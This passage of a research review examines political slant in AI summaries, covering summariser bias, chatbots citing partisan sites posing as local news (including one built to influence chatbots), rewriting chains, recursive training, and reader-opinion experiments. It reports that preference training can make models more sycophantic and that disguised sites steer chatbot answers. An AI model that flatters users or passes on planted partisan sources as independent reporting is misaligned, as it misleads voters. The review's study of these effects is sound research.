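Huang and colleagues also tried several remedies on the medium-sized models. In separate prompts, they told the model to avoid political bias, told it that it was an unbiased assistant, gave it step-by-step rules for covering each side, and named each article's publisher and leaning while asking for proportional treatment. The step-by-step prompt gave the most consistent improvement. The prompt with the publishers' leanings lowered the summaries' general quality the most.

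As a side effect, the prompts made summaries from all three families mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. The prompts barely changed how closely a summary's tone towards the main figures matched that of the articles. The researchers also had the largest model in each family pick the fairest of that family's summaries. This narrowed the equality gap for Llama, did almost nothing for Qwen and made most of Gemma's scores worse.

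### Which voices survive

The order of the articles made no significant difference in any of Huang and colleagues' 195 comparisons. But each set had only about four articles, and order seems to matter more in larger sets.

In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024), models received about ten opinion passages, half from the left and half from the right, and wrote one sentence on each side's view. All the models took more from the first passage than from later ones, and slightly more from long passages than from short ones. GPT-4o and the largest Llama model were the least affected. If a search tool lists one side's pages first, that side could therefore get more of the summary.

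Deas and McKeown also expected the models to favour passages full of emotionally charged words, but the models took less from both the most and the least charged passages. The human-written summaries showed the same pattern, though more weakly. Leaving out the angriest sources would tend to soften a summary.

The European Parliament debates that Cunningham and colleagues used were longer still, at about 25 speeches each. To find out what the summaries preserved, the researchers gave a separate model only the summary and had it reconstruct what each speaker had said. They then compared the reconstruction with the speech and calculated two scores. Recall is low if the summary left out much of what the speaker said, and precision is low if it attributed claims to the speaker that the speech doesn't support.

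Speakers from left-of-centre parties had an advantage, mainly in recall, which amounts to a drift to the left. The advantage was clearest in the Claude models' summaries.

Speaking order also had a large effect. When the models summarised a whole debate at once, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B, favoured late ones and omitted many of those in the middle. GPT-5 came closest to treating all speakers evenly. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not reduce the effect.

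A two-stage method reduced the effect of speaking order. The model first summarised each speech on its own, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, and then combined the results. The method also revealed a party gap in Phi-4's summaries, which had been impossible to measure before because Phi-4 had dropped so many speakers of all parties.

The party comparison adjusts for speaking order but not for language, and the Claude models represented speakers of other languages less fully than English speakers. If left-of-centre groups had more English speakers, language would account for part of their advantage.

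### Articles written from a set of opinions

*Fair or Framed?* describes an experiment that varied the political balance of its sources. Seven models wrote 10,850 news articles on 31 topics, each from ten invented interview statements. One, three, five, seven or nine of the ten speakers were on the left and the rest on the right. GPT-4o then labelled each article left, neutral or right based on its headline, quotations and narrative.

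Even when the speakers were evenly divided, only 11% of the articles were neutral on average. The share ranged from 6.5% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 23.9% for Mixtral. However, each model was told that it was a journalist with no obligation to be neutral and could take any position. Summarisers aren't normally given that freedom, so these figures are weak evidence of how often they would take sides.

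The researchers also tested whether models favour one side more than the other when it is outnumbered. They took the share of articles that leaned left when left-wing speakers were in the minority, and subtracted the share that leaned right when right-wing speakers were in the minority. A model that wrote left-leaning articles 40% of the time in the first case and right-leaning ones 15% of the time in the second would score 0.25. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.25, GPT-3.5 scored 0.16, Mistral Small scored 0.07, and GPT-4o scored almost exactly zero.

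According to *Fair or Framed?*, models with a positive score amplify the views they favour when few speakers hold them, and follow the majority when it already shares those views. This is a looser use of "amplify", because a left-leaning article based on mostly right-wing statements reverses the slant of its sources. Following a left-wing majority could be amplification in the strict sense if a majority of seven in ten speakers led to a completely one-sided article, but that can't be detected with only three labels.

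A separate test showed that a model's stated political opinions poorly predict the slant of its articles. When asked to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing statement, GPT-4o chose the left-wing one 98% of the time, but 47% of the articles it wrote leaned right.

The models reversed the meaning of 33% to 38% of the quotations. Each reversal takes a speaker from one side and adds one to the other, which changes the gap between them by two. With DeepSeek-R1, 67% of the reversals made a right-wing speaker appear left-wing. If it quoted five speakers from each side and reversed 35% of the quotations in that proportion, readers would see about six speakers on the left and four on the right.

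All these results depend on GPT-4o's labels, including those for its own articles. Its labels matched those of two human raters almost perfectly, but the check covered only 150 articles, all about immigration and all written by the same model.

### Chatbots that find their own sources

The researchers chose the sources in these experiments, but a chatbot that searches the web writes its own queries, reads some of the results and cites a few of them. Its choice of pages can bias the answer before it starts writing.

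Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, recorded those choices before the November midterms. Every day for 18 days, they asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 US Senate races, collecting more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day.

The models also cited different kinds of source. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. The most-cited news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok.

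Two chatbots could therefore summarise their sources faithfully and still give a voter quite different accounts of a race. This also makes amplification harder to measure, because an auditor has to save the pages each model used. An auditor who compared the answer with other articles couldn't tell whether a difference came from the choice of sources or from how the model summarised them.

A campaign site is partisan, but it is open about it. Other sites hide their politics behind names that sound like local newspapers. In NewsGuard's September 2026 audit, 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one of them. Novaknown also gives a rate for each chatbot, and since each apparently answered 24 questions, the rates convert into counts:

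| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

With so few questions, only the larger differences are informative. The questions also involved twelve particular lookalike sites, six on each side, so the rates don't measure how often voters come across such sites in ordinary use. NewsGuard sells source ratings, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

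Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. These add up to 81, so no answer cited lookalike sites from both sides. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published far more often during the period. A network can therefore increase its share of the answers just by publishing more, even if the chatbots don't select sources by their politics. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

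Journalists found similar cases shortly before the election. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT wrote at the top of its answer that the Democrat Sean McCann had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and it cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat, and NPR could not find out who ran them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

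The right also had success with the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site controlled by one man and designed to influence chatbots. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes *Washington Post* tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofit groups, but by the second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief.

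### A partisan claim without its label

Readers use what they know about a source to decide how much to trust it. Most people would trust a claim about a candidate's plan less if it came from the candidate's campaign than if it came from the local paper. A lookalike site takes advantage of this by presenting itself as a local paper.

Suppose a landlords' association secretly runs a site called the Statehouse Ledger, which reports that the rent cap will cost 4,000 building jobs. Here are three ways a chatbot could report the claim:

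| Version | Loaded words? | Does the reader know who is speaking? |
|---|---|---|
| The cap will cost 4,000 building jobs, according to the Statehouse Ledger. | No | No |
| The cap will cost 4,000 building jobs, according to the Statehouse Ledger, a site run by a landlords' association. | No | Yes |
| The disastrous cap will wipe out 4,000 building jobs, according to the Statehouse Ledger. | Yes | No |

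The third version is amplification through stronger wording. Readers and classifiers can detect "disastrous", and an editor can fix the sentence by deleting that word and changing "wipe out" to "cost".

The first version is a faithful paraphrase with its attribution intact, so there is nothing to delete. Its slant score would be about the same as the article's, and it therefore does not count as amplification. But a reader may mistake the landlords' claim for independent reporting and believe it more readily as a result. This differs from a summariser dropping an attribution, because here the source itself concealed who was behind the claim. Comparing the answer with the article will not reveal the problem, so someone has to find out who owns the site.

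Models may be as easily fooled as readers by a new site with the name of an ordinary local paper. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found that language models could recognise an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but struggled to do so from the text of its articles. The name of such a site gives no sign of its politics, so a model would have to rely on the text.

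Disguised sites can also distort the balance of a summary drawn from many sources. If five of ten pages come from one network under five different names, a model that gives every page equal space will devote half of its answer to a single sponsor's material, and the reader will see what looks like five newspapers agreeing. The Beacon and its sister sites belong to a larger group of 37, most of which promote Democrats.

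A search product can avoid such sites at least some of the time. Huo reports that Google's products avoided the ones promoting House Democrats. But in NewsGuard's audit, which covered other sites, Google's Gemini cited a partisan lookalike site in 10 of its 24 answers.

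## Does slant build up when machine text is summarised or trained on again?

A chatbot may base its answer on an article that another model has already shortened. If each rewrite moves the text slightly in the same direction, a shift too small to notice in one summary could become large after several. This repeated rewriting changes the text without retraining the models.

Recursive training is slower and changes the models themselves. Developers train new models on web text, some of which earlier models wrote, so a slant in one generation's writing could become stronger in the next.

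### Passing a text down a chain

Researchers study repeated rewriting with transmission chains, in which one model rewrites a text, a second model rewrites the result, and so on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, using 20 human-written texts and six models. Every model in a chain received the same instruction, either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. At each step the researchers measured the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

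They were looking for attractors, values that texts move towards wherever they start. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly moves every text toward the fixed point *I*/(1 − *s*). The strength of this attractor is 1 − |*s*|. For example, if *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4 for positivity, a gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends the first chain at 0.1, and further chains bring it closer to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A text that starts at 0.5 stays there.

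Every combination of model, instruction and property had a fixed point. The pull towards it was strongest for toxicity, which soon fell almost to zero. The pull was weaker for length, with texts tending to shrink with GPT-3.5 and grow with GPT-4o-mini.

Post-training probably explains much of the difference. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after post-training and found that the post-trained versions had a stronger pull on toxicity and a weaker pull on reading difficulty. The researchers suggest this is because most people dislike toxic text but disagree about how difficult a text should be.

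The experiment did not measure political slant. Slant may behave like toxicity, since developers also train models to sound neutral. If so, text that is rewritten repeatedly would settle near the political centre. This is a guess, and testing it may take more than one rewrite. In one set of chains, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first rewrite, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine.

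A straight line can also hide what happens to individual texts. With both Llama models, positivity scores gathered around two separate values, and an average of the two would describe few of the texts. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly processed sentences can also fall into cycles or keep changing. If political slant gathered around two values, one on the left and one on the right, repeated processing could make both sides' articles more partisan, which could not happen if all texts moved toward a single value.

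### How repetition can erase slant or create it

Suppose each rewrite keeps 80% of a text's distance from the fixed point. In the browser audit, Chrome's summaries kept about 80% of the articles' average distance from the centre, so the figure is realistic for one pass. If *c* is the fixed point, the slant after *n* steps is:

*sₙ* = *c* + 0.8ⁿ × (*s₀* − *c*)

The table applies this to three articles, first with the fixed point at the centre and then with it half a point to the left:

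| Fixed point | Article | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +0.80 | +0.33 | +0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| −0.5 | +1 | +0.70 | −0.01 | −0.34 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.45 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.66 | −0.55 |

Repetition gradually removes the slant if the fixed point is at the centre. If it is at −0.5, the neutral article gains a left slant, and the right-leaning one becomes neutral and then crosses to the left. The first step moves the neutral article by only 0.1, which a judge using whole-number scores would usually miss. But repetition can't push a text beyond the fixed point, so this chain would never turn a neutral article into a far-left one.

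In the browser audit, the browsers softened an average of 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, and moved about 2.6% of neutral articles to each side. If each further round of summarising changed the same proportions, a rough estimate is that about 85% of the texts would eventually be neutral, compared with 61% of the original articles.

On gender and diversity, where the browsers moved 14% of neutral articles left and 3% right, the mix would settle at about 54% neutral, 40% left and 6% right. At that point, the 14% of neutral texts that move left and the 19% of left-leaning texts that return to neutral are each about 7.5% of the total, so the two flows balance. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the rates include the judge's errors and a model has less to cut from a summary than from an article.

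A small experiment on gender bias found something like an off-centre fixed point. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model write instructions for three rounds, using each round's output as prompts for the next. By one measure, the share of biased instructions rose from 8% to 11% in the group that started low and fell from 27% to 20% in the group that started high. By a second measure, the low group rose from 20% to 34% and the high group stayed near 54%. So the position of a fixed point, and perhaps its existence, can depend on the measure.

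### Moderate in tone, missing a side

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 steps with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each model to share the important parts of a text with the next one. To test how certainty changed along the chain, they wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely sure. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended close to 4.4.

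Content did not survive as well. A 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries shrank to about 50 words and kept an average of 8.8 of its 26 tracked details. The city's name always survived, but half the hedges were gone after one step. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, so even a short chain can lose much of the content.

In a third test, the text presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, as measured by counting keywords. Yet the text rarely argued for a position, with an average advocacy score of 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. In another test, on competing political arguments, strong arguments survived while weaker but valid ones disappeared.

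A chain of models could therefore make a political article calmer and more one-sided at the same time. For example, if the Democrats' argument is the weaker of two, the chain may drop it even if no model is biased towards the Republicans. Some of these losses probably occurred because each model was instructed to share only the important parts.

### How much depends on the instruction

In the chains run by Perez and colleagues, the attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Models' own tendencies shaped the result more when the task gave them more freedom. Summarising probably lies in between, since the model must keep to the article but selects what to include.

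*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports a rerun of an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents had been told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that phrase, the message lost its original meaning significantly faster.

The researchers also told some agents to be as inaccurate as possible, and found no statistically significant difference between them and agents given no accuracy instruction. This does not show that leaving out the instruction is as harmful as asking for errors. If the published coefficients are on the same scale, the estimated difference between the two groups was four times as large as the effect of removing the instruction, but much less precise.

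Repeated translation gives a similar result. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts, including 150 BBC articles, into another language and back up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined in court for dropping stone slabs became one about a bus that received compensation after a rock hit it. A model can make such an error without any political lean, but in a political story the error could shift blame from one party to the other. Stricter prompts and less random word choice reduced the distortion. With Llama, the news articles lost accuracy more than four times as fast through Thai as through French.

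### Training on machine-written news

In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues provide the main evidence that recursive training increases political slant. They first fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, by training it further on 1,518 American news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

The model then wrote a new version of each article. It received the headline, followed by successive passages of 64 tokens from the original, and wrote the next 64 tokens each time. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on these machine-written articles and continued for ten rounds. A classifier labelled every article left, centre or right.

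Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and reached 67.6% in the sixth round of machine-written ones, then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so the right-leaning share grew mainly because the left-leaning share shrank. In one series of articles, "undocumented immigrants" became "illegal immigrants".

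However, the writing deteriorated as the slant grew, a problem known as model collapse. By the tenth round, most of the text was incoherent. In one sample, even the model trained only on human articles kept repeating "We're going to keep the families together". The classifier gave that sample a 99.6% chance of being centrist, while the researchers judged that its framing favoured the right. Slant scores for such text are hard to interpret.

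The way GPT-2 generated text may also have exaggerated the trend. The researchers selected each token by a fixed rule instead of random sampling so that others could reproduce the results. If the rule was to pick the most likely token, a model that gave "illegal" a 55% probability and "undocumented" 45% would write "illegal" every time, and the next model would be trained on text without the word "undocumented". The researchers did not test this explanation.

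Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that slant and collapse have separate causes, because changes in the two were linked to largely different neurons. Of GPT-2's 9,216 neurons, 3,243 were linked to slant and 1,033 to quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate causes. But a similar overlap would also be expected if many of the links were accidental.

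Keeping some human text helped in this experiment. When the researchers included 10% of the real articles in each round, only 41.9% of the final articles leaned right. In another run, which began with only centrist articles, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Keeping real articles did not prevent this, so Wang, Wu and colleagues concluded in the version they published in 2025 that bias can grow even without collapse. They count the rise as amplification, but it is the opposite in the sense used here, because the output moved towards the centre and closer to the human articles, which were all centrist.

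### Political tweets that became more neutral

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, got a different result with tweets by US senators. In each of 20 rounds, they fine-tuned a fresh model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on a sample from a pool of tweets, then added the model's tweets and newly sampled human ones to the pool. They repeated this with five mixtures, from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and used a larger Llama model as the judge.

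Over the rounds, neutral tweets became more common and those at both extremes became rarer, while the share of moderately partisan tweets hardly changed. The average slant of each mixture moved in one of three ways:

| Human tweets | What happened to the average |
|---|---|
| Strongly left or strongly right | Moved towards the centre |
| Moderately left | Moved further left |
| Moderately right | Crossed to the left |

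A fixed point slightly left of centre would produce this pattern. But an average can also move left without any tweet becoming left-wing. If two tweets in ten go from far right (+2) to neutral (0), the average falls by 0.4. Kovač and colleagues think that neutral tweets replacing extreme ones may explain the changes in the averages.

### When does a trait grow?

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the cycle. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They tested seven traits in newer models with up to 70 billion parameters, including sycophancy, cynicism about human nature and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. None of the traits was partisan.

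When models learned by imitating documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also rare when they imitated chat answers, and it was hard to reproduce. One trait, a superstitious optimism, grew stronger when the first model had learned it from 24 examples but nearly disappeared with 26. When a trait did grow, the text usually became less coherent, and one model ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis.

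Preference training gave a different result. In each round, the researchers trained the model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. When each round started from the previous round's model, the traits they tested often grew steadily while the answers stayed fairly coherent. This growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model each time.

The likely reason is that imitation trains a model to match a fixed target and does not push it further. Preference training rewards a difference from the original, and when each round builds on the last, the differences add up. A company that repeatedly updated one model to suit users who like agreement could make the model more sycophantic. Political slant could grow in the same way if users preferred partisan answers, but the experiment did not test that.

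Another small model did become more biased when trained on its own text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on biographies and then on biographies it had written itself. They scored how unequally the model recognised men's and women's professions. Over five rounds the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, and the increase began before the model lost much general knowledge. When they restarted from the same earlier model each round, the score reached 17.9. With a different way of generating the biographies, however, the score rose and then fell back to 13.5 without restarts, and reached 18.9 with them. The study shows that training a model on its own text can strengthen a bias, but it did not test political slant.

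### Why the results differ

| Study | Parameters | Bias or trait | Human text after the first round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | About 0.1 billion | Political slant of news | None, or 10% | Right-leaning share grew without human text |
| Kovač and colleagues | 1–1.7 billion | Political slant of tweets | New human tweets added each round | More neutral tweets |
| Roe and colleagues | 1–70 billion | Seven non-partisan traits | None | Rarely grew through imitation, often through continued preference training |
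| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.5 billion | Gender and occupation | None, or opening words only | Grew in most set-ups |

The share of human text is the best-supported explanation for the two political results, because researchers varied it within an experiment. Adding 10% real articles reduced GPT-2's move to the right. In Kovač and colleagues' separate test with ordinary tweets, quality and diversity hardly fell when models supplied one-sixteenth of the new text, fell further as that share rose, and levelled off once models supplied about half. They did not report the same test for political slant. Human text also pulls a model towards its own political balance, so a one-sided collection would preserve a slant.

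The preference-training results show that the selection of outputs also matters, at least for non-partisan traits. On the web, people choose which machine-written articles to publish and share. If they favour the more partisan ones, the next model will train on a more partisan sample than the last model produced. None of the four studies included this kind of human selection, so its effect on political slant is unknown.

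The explanation based on model size is also a guess. GPT-2 is by far the smallest and oldest model in the table, and larger models may copy text more faithfully. But the two political studies also differed in the kind of text, the method of choosing words, the amount of human material and the measure of slant. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to run the same articles through the same loop with small and large models from one family.

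## Do slanted summaries change what readers think?

A summary that a judge model rates as partisan may still leave readers with the same views as the article would have. To test whether slant affects readers, researchers have to give people different versions of a text and compare their opinions. The clearest result on political opinions comes from an experiment about history rather than news.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) recruited a sample of 1,912 people that resembled the US population. Everyone read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia, and the rest read one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian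 and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions from survey data. All the versions were factually accurate.

After each summary, readers answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use their curricula to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

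| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 to the left |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 to the left |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | 0.13 to the right |

The default version moved the average by a tenth of a point, equivalent to one reader in ten moving a whole point to the left and the rest not moving. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the default version would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the text made no difference. Shu and colleagues make the change sound larger than it is by describing it as a shift from a moderate stance towards a "somewhat liberal" one, because the two averages, 3.47 and 3.57, fall on either side of the midpoint between those labels.

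The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers left by similar amounts (0.18 to 0.21 points), so it didn't widen the gap between them. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points further right. This makes it the only version that may have pushed liberals and conservatives apart.

The default version had no significant effect on any of the three groups separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis also found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. This fits poorly with the overall result and makes the default version's the least certain of the three effects.

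In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said he was a little surprised to find any effect. The researchers had deliberately chosen obscure events, and he thought well-known ones, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have had no effect. Political news falls between the two, because a reader may know nothing about a new bill but have firm views on the president who supports it.

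The experiment also doesn't test amplification directly. Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's account of the events with Wikipedia's, but they don't describe Wikipedia as the text that GPT-4o summarised. They found that people who read GPT-4o's account ended up slightly further left than people who read Wikipedia's.

### A one-sided summary of balanced sources

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came closer to testing a summary against its sources. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words that GPT-4o had written from those results, after being told to emphasise only the benefits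 or only the harms. The control group saw only the results.

On a six-point scale, the benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than in the control group, and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two groups ended up almost 0.8 points apart, although they were shown the same 12 results.

The harm summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, such as restrictions on the sale of raw milk. These effects were slightly smaller, at 0.21 and 0.23 standard deviations. The benefit summaries had no significant effect on either. Harm summaries changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. Benefit summaries had larger effects on people who knew little about the topic.

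The experiment was about health and its summaries were deliberately slanted, so an ordinary political summary could have a much smaller effect. Participants couldn't click on the results. Half finished the study in under five minutes, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted. Repetition may also explain part of the effect, because anyone who read both the summary and the results read one side's points twice.

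### One news article rewritten four ways

*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) compared a news article with AI-rewritten versions of it. The article was about local officials preparing for disasters without counting on help from FEMA, the US federal emergency agency. The researchers used ChatGPT and Grok to produce versions with neutral or extreme emotional language, and with one or both sides' views. Each version had 45 readers, and another 45 people read the original.

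Readers rated the article's bias and trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and their own emotions from 1 to 5:

| Version | Bias | Trustworthiness | Disgust | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 2.62 | 2.84 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| Extreme, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 3.36 | 3.53 |

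Extreme language made readers more disgusted and anxious, but none of the rewrites differed significantly from the original in perceived bias or trustworthiness. The neutral one-sided version is the most relevant to AI summaries because it resembles a calm summary that leaves out the other side, and readers rated it almost exactly as biased as the original. This suggests that people don't easily notice a missing viewpoint when they have nothing to compare the text with.

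However, with 45 readers per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations, four times the default effect in the history experiment. The quality of the answers is also doubtful. After reading the original article, which was about disasters, people reported more happiness (3.47) than anger (2.93). Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of 225 sets of written comments, some because they were copied, off-topic or clearly written by a chatbot, but kept the same people's ratings.

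The 180 people who read a rewritten article didn't know at first that AI had rewritten it. The researchers then told them, showed them the original and asked for new ratings. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point, or 0.21 standard deviations, although the paper's abstract gives the opposite result, that disclosure modestly improved trust. Readers learned about the AI and saw the original at the same stage, so either could have caused the fall.

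The disclosure didn't help people recognise which versions were slanted. Readers of the neutral version were about as likely as other readers to say the AI had distorted the article or pushed an agenda. The researchers never asked about policy, so the experiment can't show whether any version changed readers' political opinions.

### Ten days of slanted news

Most of these experiments involved a single sitting. *News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated exposure with a news app that 3,478 Americans installed on their phones. GPT-4o shortened Associated Press reports to about 300 words, then rewrote the summaries in several styles, including liberal and conservative ones. For example, the liberal version of a report might stress how far inflation had fallen from its peak, and the conservative version that inflation was still above target.

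Some users could choose a style. The others received one randomly chosen style throughout and didn't know that different versions existed. For ten days, the researchers paid users $1 for each day they read at least three articles. Users spent about four minutes a day in the app. The researchers surveyed them when the ten days ended and again ten days later.

Users who could choose political versions did so about a quarter of the time, almost always picking their own side's. But Chopra and colleagues found almost no effect on users' hostility towards the other party or on how consistently they took liberal or conservative positions across five issues. Users who unknowingly received only liberal or only conservative news showed no effect either.

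This is the best evidence that slanted summaries don't quickly polarise people, but it doesn't rule out smaller or different effects. The slant was mild, and raters who compared a political version with the plain one identified its direction only about 70% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Each fixed style had only about 250 users, and some dropped out before the surveys. A measure of polarisation would also miss the effect of summaries that moved everyone slightly to the left, as in the history experiment, because the distance between the two sides wouldn't change.

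Experiments with human-written news give similar results. Chopra and colleagues pooled randomised trials that varied how much news people saw or how well it matched their politics, and found average effects on polarisation close to zero. In a large Facebook experiment, Levy found no evidence that the political leaning of news outlets changed people's opinions, although news from the other side reduced hostility towards that side's party.

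Changing how much hostility people see may affect them more than changing the slant. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. According to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, the experiment lasted ten days, involved just over 1,200 people, and shifted polarisation by an amount that had previously taken at least three years. Current browser summaries tend to remove anger, so on this evidence they are more likely to calm readers than to polarise them.

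### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, compared the political opinions of people who read a political article with those of people who read an ordinary AI summary of it. The nearest equivalent is a reader test about shopping from the project by Alessa and colleagues on changes in sentiment, reported in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. People said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a positive AI summary of a review, and 52.3% of the time after reading the original. This large difference may not carry over to politics, where people are more likely to have firm beliefs than they are about an unfamiliar pair of headphones.

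A political version would need articles from the left, centre and right, with the summaries that current products write by default. Researchers would score every pair for slant and include summaries that sharpened, softened and preserved it. They would then assign readers at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What people read | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full article | The effect of the source |
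| 2 | The AI summary | The effect of replacing the source with the summary |
| 3 | A balanced human summary of the same length | How much of the difference comes from brevity |
| 4 | An unrelated article | What people think without reading about the issue |

The summary would have amplified the article's influence if group 2 ended up further towards the article's side than group 1. For neutral articles, the equivalent would be a shift towards the side the summary introduced.

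The experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many people. The experiment would also need dozens of articles, because a result from one or two may depend on their subject. A second survey some weeks later would be needed to see whether the effect lasted.

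### From small effects to large audiences

What follows is extrapolation. If a million people read a summary that moved opinion as much as GPT-4o's default history did, the total change would equal 100,000 people each moving one point on a five-point scale. A popular model could also have more influence than any one newspaper, because its slant would reach readers of rival newspapers, whose own slants partly offset each other.

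But in the audit by Xia and colleagues, only about 5.3% of neutral articles received a slanted summary. If each of those summaries moved its readers by 0.1 points, the average shift across all readers of neutral articles would be about 0.005 points. Even that shift would largely cancel out, because the summaries slanted in each direction about equally often. The browsers also softened far more articles than they made more extreme, so their overall effect on readers may well be moderating.

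Repeated exposure could make a small effect larger, but the effects can't simply add up. If every summary moved readers 0.1 points to the left and nothing faded, 16 summaries would take the average reader in the history experiment past the end of the scale. If someone instead read one such summary a day and a fifth of the accumulated shift faded before the next, the shift would level off at 0.5 points. If half faded, it would level off at 0.2 points. Neither the history experiment nor the search experiment measured fading, so we don't know which figure is more realistic.

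The effect also depends on what people would have read otherwise. If they would have opened the article, only the difference between the article and the summary matters. The whole summary is new to people who would have read nothing, so a faithful summary of a partisan article could influence them more than a slightly distorted summary of a neutral one.

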